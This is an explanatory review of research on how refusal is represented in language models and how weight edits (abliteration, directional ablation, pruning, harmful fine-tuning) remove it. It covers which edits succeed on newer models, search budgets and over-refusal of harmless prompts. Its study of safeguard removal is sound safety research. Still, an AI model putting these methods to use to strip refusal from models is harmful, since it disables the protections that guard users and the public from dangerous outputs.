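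*Minionese* covers 18 languages and three models, and treats refusal as a threshold, where the model refuses when its activation's position along the refusal direction, $\hat{r}^\top x$, exceeds some value $\tau$. Under plain translation, Llama 3.1 8B failed to refuse about 8% of harmful prompts in languages with the most training data, such as English and Spanish, and over 70% in languages with less. A linear probe could still tell harmful from harmless prompts in all but the languages with the least training data, with an AUC of at least 0.85. AUC is the chance that the probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, and guessing gives 0.5.

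On this account, a harmful request in Hindi or Turkish can be clearly detectable in the activations without moving them far enough along the refusal direction to cause a refusal. In Yoruba and Zulu, the probe's performance fell almost to chance in the late layers, so the problem seems to start with detecting harm. The behavioural figures may overstate compliance, though, because the benchmark counted any answer that a classifier did not label a refusal as a successful attack. Its coherence check covered only language, characters and length, so a confused answer could pass. Still, the findings are consistent with languages sharing a refusal direction that some of them activate only weakly.

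### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests that are not harmful. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, by Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, covers 11 categories of prompt. Seven concern safety or content policy, including hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. The other four are requests that lack needed information, have no definite answer, exceed the model's abilities or treat the model as a person.

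Joad and colleagues computed a difference in means for each of 11 categories in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. In Gemma 2 9B, the directions for crime and hate speech had a cosine similarity of 0.92, while those for crime and incomplete requests had a similarity of 0.40. Some pairs were nearly perpendicular. A clustering algorithm put the directions for the seven safety and policy categories in one group and the other four in a second. Directions estimated from different samples of the same category had average similarities above 0.95, so sampling noise does not explain the differences between categories.

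Subject matter could explain some of the differences, since prompts about crime and prompts about missing attachments differ in subject as well as in the reason for refusing. However, each category covered many subjects, and politics and law appeared in all 11. The researchers also rewrote prompts to keep their subject but change the reason for refusing. When safety prompts became requests beyond the model's abilities, the new direction made Gemma cite its limitations in 26 of 50 refusals, up from 6. Two of the six kinds of rewriting did not shift the reasons as intended, so subject and reason for refusal are only partly separable.

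Adding the directions gave much more uniform results than their geometry suggests. At full strength, every one of the 11 made Gemma refuse at least 92% of harmful prompts and at least 93% of harmless ones. Joad and colleagues describe this as a shared control knob that raises wanted and unwanted refusals together. The results were uniform partly because Gemma refuses nearly everything at full strength. At a lower strength, the professional-advice direction made Gemma refuse every prompt, while the incomplete-request direction made it refuse 94% of harmful prompts and 47% of harmless ones. In Qwen 7B, the incomplete-request direction hardly changed the refusal rate.

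The directions differed more in the wording they produced. When the prompt asked how to steal money from an old lady, steering Gemma along one direction produced the answer that it was "just a text-based AI", and steering it along another produced the answer that stealing is wrong.

Ablation shows how much the kinds of refusal have in common. Gemma originally refused all 47 test prompts in each category, and Joad and colleagues then ablated one safety-derived direction. The table lists each category's similarity to the general safety direction and how often Gemma still refused after the ablation.

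| Kind of refusal | Cosine similarity to general safety direction | Still refused after ablation |
|---|---|---|
| General safety | 1.00 | 11% |
| Help with crimes | 0.73 | 0% |
| Hate speech | 0.70 | 0% |
| Safety concerns in context | 0.66 | 15% |
| Inappropriate topics | 0.65 | 0% |
| Over-refusal test | 0.63 | 4% |
| Professional advice | 0.51 | 6% |
| No determinate answer | 0.31 | 45% |
| Beyond the model's abilities | 0.30 | 45% |
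| Treats the model as a person | 0.23 | 45% |
| Incomplete request | 0.13 | 34% |

Ablating the direction eliminated nearly all safety refusals and more than half of the others. The same direction therefore contributes to refusals unrelated to harm, but those refusals also depend on something else. Llama and Qwen showed a broadly similar pattern, with exceptions. For example, Llama still refused 43% of the prompts that raised safety concerns in context. The comparison is less reliable for these two models because the researchers had chosen the prompts based on what Gemma refused.

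Joad and colleagues looked for the common part using sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rebuild an activation from a few of many thousands of learned features. For each category, they listed the 1,000 features that fired more often on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones. In one middle layer of Gemma, 893 features appeared on all 11 lists. A direction built from just ten features per category could also increase refusal much more than one built from random features.

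The researchers infer that refusal has a shared core of features, with a tail of features for particular styles and subjects. The ten-feature result supports this better than the overlap does. Ten of the 11 categories were compared with the same pool of harmless prompts, so a feature that distinguishes that pool from almost any other text could have appeared on all ten lists. The researchers also took the activations just before the reply begins, when different reasons for refusing may already have merged into a common way of saying no.

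### Do many directions make refusal harder to remove?

Ablating one direction is often enough to remove refusal, even in models with several refusal directions. Wollschläger and colleagues found this when they ablated directions sampled from the concept cones one at a time. Their result is evidence that the directions do not act as backups for each other, unlike the attention heads in Llama 2, where refusal survived the loss of the six heads that Arditi and Obeso had identified. A model with a five-dimensional cone therefore gives an attacker more edits to choose from rather than requiring five.

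The representationally independent directions look more like backups, since ablating one of them leaves much of the refusal intact. But the subtraction that removes one direction from the weights can remove several perpendicular ones in the same calculation, and five directions would take up about a tenth of a percent of the dimensions in Qwen 2.5 14B. A large loss of abilities from the edit could protect the model, but the number of directions does not determine the size of that loss.

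Even when one direction fails, another single direction may work. In Gemma, a direction that Joad and colleagues estimated from general safety prompts stopped only 1.8% of refusals across all categories, while one estimated from a different selection of prompts in the same dataset stopped 75.8%. A single direction estimated from prompts pooled across all 11 categories stopped 46% on average over five samples, and 74% at best. (The paper's main table lists 81% for this pooled direction, but its appendix assigns that figure to a different selection.) *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration* (Petrov, 2026) likewise found that the choice of comparison prompts decided whether ablation removed all refusals or almost none, though it used only one small model and ten test prompts.

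The surviving refusals also hinder an attacker less than one would expect from their number. Most of those left in Gemma were replies to incomplete, unanswerable or impossible requests. A model can still correctly reply that it cannot listen to a recording, for example, without refusing to help someone commit a crime.

The inference would be sound for a model that kept refusing harmful requests, or became useless, after an attacker removed every direction they could find. None of these studies found such a model among those with ordinary safety training. Joad and colleagues make no claim about models with 70 billion or more parameters, whose internal mechanisms may be more redundant.

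## Why does safety training leave refusal in so small a part of the model?

Safety training covers fraud, weapons, hate speech and much else, yet ablating one direction often undoes most of it. The transformer architecture doesn't obviously require this. Researchers have proposed that safety training mostly changes the first words of an answer, that it changes the model only slightly and leaves its abilities intact, and that it reuses a representation of harm learned in pretraining. All three could be true. The evidence is uneven because it is much easier to show that refusal occupies a small part of a model than to show why training put it there.

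### The first few words

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) call safety training shallow if it changes a model's behaviour mainly over the first few tokens of its answer. They noticed how uniform refusals were in the chat models of the time. On a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions, Llama 2 7B opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Gemma 7B opened with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time.

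They then forced the corresponding base models to begin with such an opening. Without a forced opening, the Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. The rate fell to 14.4% when the answer had to begin with "I apologize", and to 2.1% with "I apologize, but I cannot". For the Gemma base model, the figures were 85.4%, 14.1% and 1.0%. Text that begins with an apology usually goes on to decline, and models learn this pattern in pretraining. A developer can therefore train a model to refuse by doing little more than raising the probability of a few opening tokens.

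This shows that a shortcut exists, but not that chat models have taken it. To find out, Qi and colleagues compared each chat model with its base model token by token. They paired every harmful instruction $x$ with a harmful answer $y$, gave both models the instruction and the first $t-1$ tokens of the answer, and compared their predictions for token $t$. The measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

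$$D_t = \sum_v \pi_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \, \log \frac{\pi_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

where $\pi(v \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability that a model gives to token $v$. The divergence is zero if the two models predict the same thing. Suppose that only "I" and "Sure" can come first, that the chat model gives them 0.9 and 0.1, and that the base model gives them 0.1 and 0.9. Then $D_1 = 0.9 \ln 9 - 0.1 \ln 9 \approx 1.76$. If later in the answer the chat model splits its prediction 0.6 to 0.4 and the base model 0.5 to 0.5, the divergence is only about 0.02.

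In the real models, the divergence was also much higher at the first few tokens than later on. Once a harmful answer is under way, the chat model continues it much as the base model would. As Qi and colleagues prefilled more of the harmful answer, the attack success rate rose from near zero to over 50%.

Harmful fine-tuning also has its largest effect on the opening of a response. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on 100 harmful examples, the attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six training steps, and the first tokens changed most. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) reports that harmful fine-tuning cut the probability of a refusal opening from 0.52–0.92 to 0.03–0.07 across five models. However, the same fine-tuning rotated the directions that represent harmfulness by 54.4° on average, so it changed more than the opening.

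Qi and colleagues suggest two reasons why safety training might change little beyond the first words of a response. In supervised training, the people who write example answers don't start a harmful answer and then decline halfway through. In reinforcement learning, the developer scores answers that the model itself has produced, and a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful beginning, so it is hardly ever penalised for continuing one. This explanation is plausible, but Qi and colleagues argue for it without testing it. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* offers a related explanation, in which training updates concentrate on early tokens because a next-token predictor tends to continue as it began.

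How far into an answer safety training has an effect depends partly on how the developer trains the model. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, with a version that staged the training as a curriculum. The curriculum version suppressed unsafe answers about three times as strongly in total. Between tokens 20 and 100, where the effect of shallow training has usually faded, its suppression was still 2.7 times as strong.

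### From repeated openings to one direction

A change to a few tokens of output is not the same as a change along one direction in the activations. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, connects the two. At the last layer, a model scores each possible token $v$ by comparing the activation $h$ with a vector $w_v$ that belongs to that token. If a training example says that the answer should begin with token $r$, the gradient of the loss with respect to $h$ is

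$$g = \sum_v p_v w_v - w_r,$$

where $p_v$ is the probability that the model currently gives to $v$. Training moves activations against the gradient, so towards $w_r$. If every refusal in the training data begins with "I", then prompts about malware, fraud and explosives all push the activations towards the same vector.

Labunets measures this concentration with the stable rank of a matrix $M$ that has one row per prompt:

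$$\mathrm{sr}(M) = \frac{\|M\|_F^2}{\|M\|_2^2}.$$

Stable rank is the total squared length of a matrix's rows divided by the largest amount of that total that lies along any single direction. It is 1 if all the rows lie on one line and 4 if they spread evenly over four perpendicular directions. For the opening tokens in the training data, it equals one divided by the fraction of refusals that start with the most common opening. If eighty refusals all begin with "I", their stable rank is 1, and if they divide equally among four openings, it is 4.

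In OLMo 2 1B, a small model whose developer publishes its intermediate training stages, Labunets subtracted the mean harmless activation from each of 60 harmful ones. The differences had a stable rank of only about 1 to 3, meaning they lay mostly along a few directions. A single training step towards refusals also changed the activations mostly along a few directions. In the middle layers, the average change had a component along the refusal direction, while a step towards compliant answers or random English words moved activations the opposite way.

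Labunets then trained versions of the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using refusals with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different openings. Labunets compared the versions once each refused at least 60% of the questions. With more varied openings, the stable rank was higher and ablating one direction removed fewer refusals.

Labunets's experiment comes closest to a causal test of why refusal is so compact, because it kept the questions the same and varied only the refusals. But it used only 40 questions and one small model that had already gone through safety training. Labunets also tried removing only one direction at a time, so varying how refusals open may only mean that an attacker has to remove several.

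### A small change to a capable model

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for the weights on which refusal depends in Llama 2 7B and 13B. For each weight $W_{ij}$ they computed a score,

$$I(W_{ij}) = \left| W_{ij} \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}} \right|,$$

which estimates how much the model's loss $L$ would change if they set that weight to zero. They computed it once on refusals of harmful requests and once on ordinary answers, and selected the weights that mattered for the refusals but not for the ordinary answers.

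Removing less than 3% of the weights in the 7B model raised the attack success rate to nearly 100%. Average accuracy on six tests of ability fell from 58% but stayed above 50%. A weight matrix in this model is a sum of 4,096 rank-one pieces, and Wei and colleagues obtained a similar result by removing fewer than 100 of them (about 2.5%).

The 3% covers only the weights used for refusal that the model doesn't need for other tasks. Refusing also requires understanding the request and writing a sentence, and the model uses those abilities in every other task too. When the researchers removed the weights with the highest safety scores, including those that ordinary answers also use, accuracy fell to about 35%.

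The ability to recognize harm is also spread across far more of the model than that figure suggests. More than half of the attention heads in Llama 2 7B carried enough information for a linear probe to separate harmful from harmless instructions with over 95% accuracy. But removing the heads with the most accurate probes stopped refusals less efficiently than removing the selected weights.

Removing weights can show whether refusal depends on them, but not why training concentrated refusal there. Wei and colleagues suggest that this sparsity may explain why fine-tuning strips refusal so easily, but their follow-up experiment makes this doubtful. They froze the weights with the highest safety scores and fine-tuned the rest on 100 harmless examples. Even with 67% of the weights frozen, the attack success rate reached 89%, compared with 94% with none frozen. Fine-tuning can apparently create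 a route around the original refusal mechanism without altering the weights that hold it.

In two other studies from 2024, both summarised in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026), training diverted the model from an ability without deleting it. Andrew Lee and colleagues found that DPO training against toxic text left the model able to produce such text but taught it to bypass that ability. Samyak Jain and colleagues found that safety fine-tuning minimally changes the MLP weights, and that this change steers unsafe inputs towards the weights' null space, which is the set of inputs that a matrix turns into zero. For example, a matrix with the single row (3, 4) turns the input (4, −3) into 3 × 4 − 4 × 3 = 0.

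Any explanation of why safety training changes so little of the model is still conjecture. A small change may already reduce the loss on the safety examples almost as far as it will go, leaving little gradient to drive a larger one.

### What the base model already has

Safety training would also have less to do if the model could already tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Arditi and colleagues found that a chat model's refusal direction already separates the two in the base model. *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that in several Qwen models, individual neurons tied to refusal in the chat version already largely separated harmful from harmless prompts in the base version. These neurons responded at the harmful words themselves in the base models, and at the tokens between the instruction and the reply in the chat models. Safety training seems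 to have mainly changed where in the prompt the neurons respond, and to a lesser extent what they respond to. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding of separate signals for harmfulness and refusal at the same two places in the prompt.

This evidence is correlational. The signal is similar before and after safety training, but that doesn't show that refusal is compact because training reused the signal. A more direct test might be to erase the signal from a base model, train the model to refuse, and check whether refusal is then spread across more of the model. None of these studies tried this.

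Labunets compares the effect of ablating the difference in means across the published stages of OLMo 2 1B. Ablation had almost no effect on the base model, but that model hardly refused anything, so there was little to remove. Ablation worked after supervised fine-tuning and worked better still after the later stages.

Some base models do refuse. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) gave three base models 250 harmless prompts that sound alarming and counted refusals by keyword. Gemma 2 9B refused 0.4%, Llama 3.1 8B 6.0% and Qwen3-8B 17.2%. This may be because recent pretraining text contains refusals written by chatbots, though Nguyen and colleagues did not investigate the cause. In a model like Qwen3-8B, at least, safety training strengthens an existing tendency to refuse.

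A chat model that is well into a harmful answer also still has the information that the answer is harmful, but that information no longer leads it to stop. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) took the marker tokens that normally open the model's turn and inserted them partway through its answer. The activations at those markers separated harmful answers from harmless ones, and did so more clearly the further the answer had gone. The answer's own tokens gave a much weaker signal.

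### Does the training method matter?

If training causes the compactness, other kinds of training might reduce it. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) expected latent adversarial training to do this. The method disturbs a model's activations during training so that the model learns to behave well despite the disturbance. The team compared the original Llama 2 7B chat model with a version trained this way and another trained with disturbances to the initial token vectors. For each model, they measured how much of the variation in the differences between activations on harmful and harmless prompts lay along the main directions. They then ablated each model's own refusal direction and measured how many harmful prompts it still refused.

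| Version of Llama 2 7B | Variation along main direction | Along next direction | Still refused after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 49.4% | 4.8% | 20.4% |
| Disturbed token vectors | 43.8% | 4.8% | 38.1% |
| Disturbed activations (latent) | 54% | 20% | 16.9% |

Latent adversarial training made refusal more concentrated. The version with the least variation along its main direction also kept the most refusals after ablation, which is consistent with concentrated refusal being easier to remove. But this comparison covers only three versions of one old model, and the gap between the original and the latent adversarial version is small enough to be chance.

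Ablation worked best at the same layer in all three versions. Young cites a different result from Wenhao Lan and colleagues (2026), whose adversarial safety training of a 7B model moved refusal to an earlier layer, where its representation also stayed low-dimensional. Fine-tuning with no safety purpose can also shift the layer at which researchers find the direction, according to *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026). In a Llama 2 7B chat model fine-tuned on medical data, the researchers added the direction from before fine-tuning at the new layer, and it still made adversarial suffixes much less effective.

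Nguyen and colleagues compared three ways of training the three base models to refuse. One method used example answers, another put written reasoning about the request's safety before each answer, and the third, ORPO, used pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In Llama and Qwen, the difference in means, adjusted for activation size, was largest in the middle layers after training on plain answers or on pairs. After training with reasoning, it grew gradually through the network without a sharp peak. In all three models, the reasoning-trained version had the most distinctive refusal direction.

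So the training method affects how a model computes refusal, at least at 8 to 9 billion parameters. The result for ORPO is less certain because it used 11,179 training prompts, while the other methods used 20,000. Reasoning spread refusal across layers in two of the models, but Nguyen and colleagues tested steering rather than directional ablation. Ablation acts on every layer at once, so a direction that builds up gradually may be no harder to remove than one that peaks in the middle layers.

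## How much refusal can be removed from recent models, and what else is damaged?

Much of the evidence on ablation comes from models released in 2024 or earlier, and model developers may have made refusal harder to remove since then. The developer of one newer editing method claims that removing a refusal direction usually works on older models but is "woefully inadequate" on the latest ones. In November 2026, Young tested that claim by applying the same edits to an older and a newer model from each of several families.

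### Five pairs of releases

Young compared four pairs of models with 22 to 32 billion parameters and one smaller pair. The newer model in each pair came out 9 to 23 months after the older one. He used direction-based edits, which estimate one or more refusal directions and remove them from the weights, and an optimisation-based edit. He tried three versions of the direction-based edit on the large pairs and four on the small one. The optimisation-based edit instead adjusts weight matrices until their outputs on harmful prompts resemble their outputs on harmless ones, while keeping the harmless outputs almost unchanged.

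For each model and method, an automated search tried about 100 edits. Young kept the one that left the fewest refusals without changing the model's behaviour on harmless prompts too much. His limit was a KL divergence of 0.1 between the original and edited models' predictions for the first token of the answer. If the original model had only two possible first tokens and gave one of them a probability of 90%, a fall to about 72% would reach this limit. He then gave each selected model 972 harmful prompts not used in the search, and used the judge model WildGuard to classify the answers.

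The three middle columns of the table show how much more often the newer model refused than the older one, in percentage points. The last column gives the lowest and highest residual refusal that the edits left in the newer model.

| Pair | Before editing | After direction-based edits (average) | After optimisation-based edit | Residual refusal in newer model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B, Qwen3.8 27B | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 | 14.0–74.3% |
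| Gemma 2 27B, Gemma 4 31B | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 | 0.6–90.1% |
| OLMo 2 32B, Olmo 3.1 32B | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 | 10.8–68.3% |
| Mistral Small 2409, Mistral Small 3.2 | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 | 4.0–28.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen3.5 4B | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 | 18.0–73.8% |

Newer models did not consistently resist removal better than older ones. After editing, the difference in refusal (newer minus older) ranged from −1 to +37 points for the direction-based edits and from −26 to +34 for the optimisation-based one. In each of the four large pairs, at least one edit left the newer model with no more refusal than the older one.

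Some of the increases also have little to do with resistance. Three of the newer models already refused more before editing. Mistral Small 3.2 originally refused 17.9 points more often than its predecessor, but the edits removed that entire difference. In the two Qwen pairs, the gap after direction-based edits was about as large as before.

OLMo is the exception. Its two models refused almost equally often before editing, but direction-based edits left 37 points more refusal in the newer one, Olmo 3.1. This may be because Olmo 3.1 learned to refuse with more varied openings, as in Labunets's experiment, but Young did not test this. The optimisation-based edit left only 10.8% of refusals in Olmo 3.1, so refusal had become harder to remove only with direction-based edits.

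An attacker needs only one edit that works, so this comparison uses the most effective edit on each model. After that edit, four of the five newer models kept between 0.3 and 13.3 percentage points more refusal than their predecessors, and Gemma 4 kept 26 points less. Refusal fell to 18% or lower in all five.

### How firm are the differences?

The search for an edit is partly random, so results can vary between runs. Young repeated every search on the small pair with a new random seed. Residual refusal changed significantly in all ten cases, by a median of 9.4 points and at most 25.2. With the first seed, the optimisation-based edit left 14.2 points more refusal in the newer model than in the older one, but with the second there was no gap.

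Young estimated from these repeats that the residual refusal of a single run has a standard deviation of about $\sigma = 9.15$ points. The difference between two independent runs then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma \approx 12.9$ points, so a gap between an older and a newer model should exceed about 26 points before it can be confidently attributed to the models. Only 5 of the 16 individual comparisons in the large pairs exceeded this threshold. If random variation is smaller near 0% and 100% and larger in between, as it may well be, only one comparison had a large enough gap. The increase in OLMo after direction-based edits is the only average in the large pairs that is distinguishable from random variation under both assumptions. Even this result assumes that the large models vary about as much as the 4B and 7B models on which Young estimated $\sigma$.

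The evidence for the optimisation-based edit is even weaker, because Young ran it only once on each large model. Both ends of its range, −26 and +34 points, therefore come from single runs. He also had to recompute each edit before saving the final model, and doing so on different hardware for the Qwen and Gemma pairs changed the number of refusals on 100 development prompts by 5 to 9. Someone else's published version of Qwen3.8 27B, edited with the same method and default settings, refused 26.4% of the test prompts, compared with 40.4% for Young's. Using that version instead would shrink the Qwen gap from 34 points to about 20.

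The results also depend on the choice of test prompts. Of the 972 prompts, 772 came from four public benchmarks and 200 were requests for malicious code that Young compiled. Gemma's increase after direction-based edits came entirely from the code requests, where the newer model kept 49.3 points more refusal than the older one, but on the public benchmarks it kept 6.8 points less. OLMo's increase appeared in both sets but was much larger on the public benchmarks (45.2 points) than on the code requests (4.8 points).

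All four public benchmarks appeared before the oldest of the ten models, so developers could have trained on their prompts or close paraphrases. A newer model might then refuse these prompts more often without resisting edits any better in general.

### What the fixed budget leaves out

Residual refusal in this study is what remained after a short search with a strict limit on side effects. On a single data-centre graphics processor, the median search took 18 minutes for a direction-based edit and 81 minutes for the optimisation-based one. An attacker can search longer, repeat with new seeds, and accept more damage to the model than Young allowed.

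The limit on divergence made a large difference to how much refusal was removed. On Qwen3.8 27B, the optimisation-based edit left 63 refusals on 100 development prompts when the limit was 0.1. Another candidate from the same search, with a divergence of no more than 0.2, left 21. These are keyword counts, which do not always match the judge's. In all eight optimisation-based runs on the large models, and in 15 of the 24 direction-based runs, the search found edits that removed more refusal but exceeded the limit.

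Young also tested eight public edits of the same models on the same prompts, and four refused less than the best model from his own search. One public version of Qwen3.8 27B refused 1.4% of the harmful prompts, compared with 14.0% for his best. For Olmo 3.1 32B, the rates were 0.7% and 10.8%. These four differed more from the original models, but their average scores on tests of ability stayed within one point of the originals' scores.

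So Young's figures are an upper bound on the refusal that would remain after a capable attacker modified the model. They are useful for comparing models under equal conditions, but 14% residual refusal does not mean that the model would refuse an attacker 14% of the time. Even Olmo 3.1's apparent resistance, the firmest result in the study, largely disappeared in the public version. Young also recorded only one answer per prompt, with the model's reasoning mode off and the most probable token chosen at each step. An attacker can ask again with random sampling, which may produce an answer to a prompt that the model refused in Young's test.

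### Incomplete edits without better safety training

When an edit fails, the cause may be the model's architecture rather than its safety training. The proof that a weight edit is equivalent to ablation assumes that the output of each matrix goes straight into the residual stream. In the Gemma and OLMo models that Young tested, the output first passes through a normalisation step, which rescales the whole vector and multiplies each entry by its own learned factor, called a gain. If $u$ is the output of the edited matrix and $\gamma$ the list of gains, the vector that enters the residual stream is

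$$y = \frac{\gamma \odot u}{\mathrm{rms}(u)},$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry and $\mathrm{rms}(u)$ is the root mean square of the entries of $u$. The edit guarantees that $\hat{r}^\top u = 0$. It does not guarantee that $\hat{r}^\top y = 0$ unless all the gains are equal.

For the same direction, (0.6, 0.8), an edited output of (4, −3) has a component of 2.4 − 2.4 = 0 along it, as intended. Ignoring the overall rescaling, normalisation with gains of 1 and 2 changes the output to (4, −6). The component along the direction is then 2.4 − 4.8 = −2.4, so normalisation has put back a component that the edit had removed.

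To see how much this mattered, Young corrected one of the direction-based edits for the gains. Residual refusal fell on all four affected large models, by 3.1 points on OLMo 2, 7.5 on Olmo 3.1, 4.2 on Gemma 2 and 19.9 on Gemma 4. At least some of the refusal that Gemma 4 kept under the uncorrected edit may therefore have been a by-product of its normalisation. But the correction also lowered Gemma 4's scores on the ability tests by an average of 21.4 points, so part of the drop in refusals may reflect a more destructive edit. The newer OLMo model still kept 57 points more refusal than the older one under the corrected edit, so the gains do not explain that gap.

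Another direction-based edit did not reduce refusal in Gemma 4. The edited model refused 90.1% of the prompts and the original 89.3%. A badly estimated direction could cause this. Reports on Gemma 3 attribute a similar failure to a few extremely large activation entries, which dominate the difference in means. Young did not establish the cause in Gemma 4. The optimisation-based edit left 0.6% residual refusal in the same model, so an auditor who had tried only the failed edit would have wrongly reported that the model was highly resistant.

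Later layers can also compensate for an edit. Young cites earlier ablation studies in which later layers partly took over the function of a disabled component. A model that compensates more strongly would keep more refusal after the same edit, even if its developer had never tried to make refusal robust. The newer Qwen models also have a different kind of attention layer, with an internal memory that might carry information about refusal outside the residual stream. Young measured neither effect. Because the models in each pair differ in architecture, size and training data as well as in safety training, his comparison cannot isolate the effect of safety training.

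### Keyword counts and the judge

The search counted refusals by looking for 33 stock phrases in the first 100 tokens of each answer. Across 42 edited models, this keyword count was on average only 0.5 points higher than the judge's. Young had expected it to undercount refusals in edited models, since a search that minimises stock phrases might find a model that refuses in other words.

But large errors in both directions offset each other in that average. The two measures differed by an average of 7 points per model, and the difference was statistically significant for 25 of the 42 models. Counting phrases in the whole answer instead of its opening raised the keyword figure to 8.4 points above the judge's. Edited models often add a warning or disclaimer late in a long answer, and a keyword search counts this as a refusal even if the rest of the answer complies.

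Young also measured agreement on individual answers with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of answers on which two raters agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 80% and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. Between keywords and WildGuard, kappa was 0.73 for the original models and about 0.4 for the edited ones. WildGuard and a second judge model reached 0.82 on the edited models.

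That makes the judges more consistent with each other, but not necessarily right, because they could share errors. No human checked the labels. WildGuard's developer also made the OLMo models and trained them partly on prompts from WildGuard's dataset. The OLMo increase was 32.3 points with the second judge and 36.9 with WildGuard, so that result does not depend on WildGuard alone.

The choice of measure can reverse a conclusion. For the optimisation-based edit, keyword-based refusal counts on the development prompts were on average 20 per 100 higher for the newer models than for the older ones, which suggested greater resistance. In three of the four large pairs, the judge's results on the test prompts suggested that the newer model was less resistant. The prompts also differed, so the change of measure may not fully explain the disagreement, but a refusal count from an editing tool is weak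 evidence about the finished model.

### Damage to abilities

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found little loss of ability except on TruthfulQA. Later results vary more. In *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, Young (2025) used several public tools to edit models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. Changes on the arithmetic test GSM8K ranged from a gain of 1.5 points to a loss of 18.8, depending on the model and the tool. GSM8K problems take several steps, so one small error can make the final answer wrong.

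The 2026 edits did less damage. Young tested knowledge, arithmetic, instruction following and two kinds of programming. Across the 42 edited models, the average change ranged from a loss of 4.2 points to a gain of 0.9, and no model lost more than 4 points on GSM8K. The largest losses were in programming. One edit lowered OLMo 2 32B's score on MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, from 44.0% to 30.8%, and another lowered Gemma 4 31B's score from 71.4% to 63.0%.

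Limiting first-token divergence did not prevent such losses. The divergence of a selected edit had almost no correlation with the change in ability (−0.03). An edited model can begin its answers as the original would and still go wrong later. A measure that compared the two models over whole answers predicted the change better, with a correlation of −0.48. Models that had drifted further from the original tended to lose more ability.

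The edits also reduced over-refusal, a side effect that users welcome. On 350 harmless prompts, refusals fell significantly in 41 of the 42 edited models. The exception was the Gemma 4 model on which the edit had failed.

### Effects on decisions that involve no refusal

Ability tests measure whether a model can find the right answer, but they reveal little about its inclinations when no answer is clearly right. Fafuła (2026) looked for changes in those inclinations in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, an independent preprint from July. He gave each model the role of research director at an investment fund and a fixed set of analysts' briefs about a Polish company. The model had to predict whether the company's share price would rise or fall, state its confidence, and acknowledge in one sentence what counted against its decision.

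Fafuła had the original and edited versions of Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 30B make decisions about 60 companies for each of 18 weeks, with five repeats, for a total of 21,600 decisions. The original models never refused the task, so any difference between the versions is a side effect of the edit.

Given the same evidence, both edited models predicted a rise more often than the originals, by 12.2 percentage points in Gemma (95% interval 8.5 to 16.0) and 7.4 points in Qwen (5.0 to 9.7). They also used fewer words expressing uncertainty when acknowledging points against their decisions. Stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by only 0.008 in Gemma and rose by 0.109 in Qwen. The edited models still followed the required format, so a general failure to follow instructions does not explain the changes. Their optimism did not make them better investors. The main share index rose by 15.4% over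 the period, and edited Gemma's apparent advantage became a disadvantage in weeks when the market fell.

The optimism result is the most reliable, because Fafuła registered that prediction before collecting the data. One of his other two main predictions failed. He treats the other, about words of doubt, as exploratory because he finalized the word list only after the run. All the edited models came from one publisher, and he compared them only with their originals, so the study can't show whether removing refusal made the models more optimistic or whether any weight change of similar size would have done the same.

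Fafuła's first comparison was flawed because the published Gemma edit came with an outdated chat template, which garbled the instructions the model received. He discarded that run and repeated it with the correct template. An edited model from the internet can differ from the original in its supporting files as well as its weights, and a tester who overlooks this may mistake the effects of a formatting error for effects of removing refusal.

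### Complying is not the same as being able

A model that no longer refuses may still fail to provide what the user asked for. In Young's large pairs, one classifier labeled 75.1% of the edited models' non-refusing answers harmful, while WildGuard labeled only 55.8% harmful. At most 0.6% of any model's answers were empty, repetitive or unreadable, so these do not account for the rest. Some of the rest were probably evasive or harmless, and others may have looked less harmful because Young cut every answer off at 512 tokens, a limit that about two thirds of the non-refusing answers reached.

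Young cites three studies that more directly separate a model's willingness to comply from its ability. Isaac David and Arthur Gervais (2026) removed a single direction and found that unsafe compliance rose from 0.10 to 0.47, while the score on a security task rose only from 0.46 to 0.50. Cristina Carleo and colleagues (2026) found that edited coding models agreed to insert vulnerabilities into programs, but that model size limited how often they succeeded. Kristina Nikolić and colleagues (2025) trained models to refuse harmless topics with checkable answers, then found that using jailbreaks to get past the refusals reduced accuracy by up to 92%. The small losses on Young's benchmarks suggest that a careful weight edit reduces accuracy much less than jailbreaks can.

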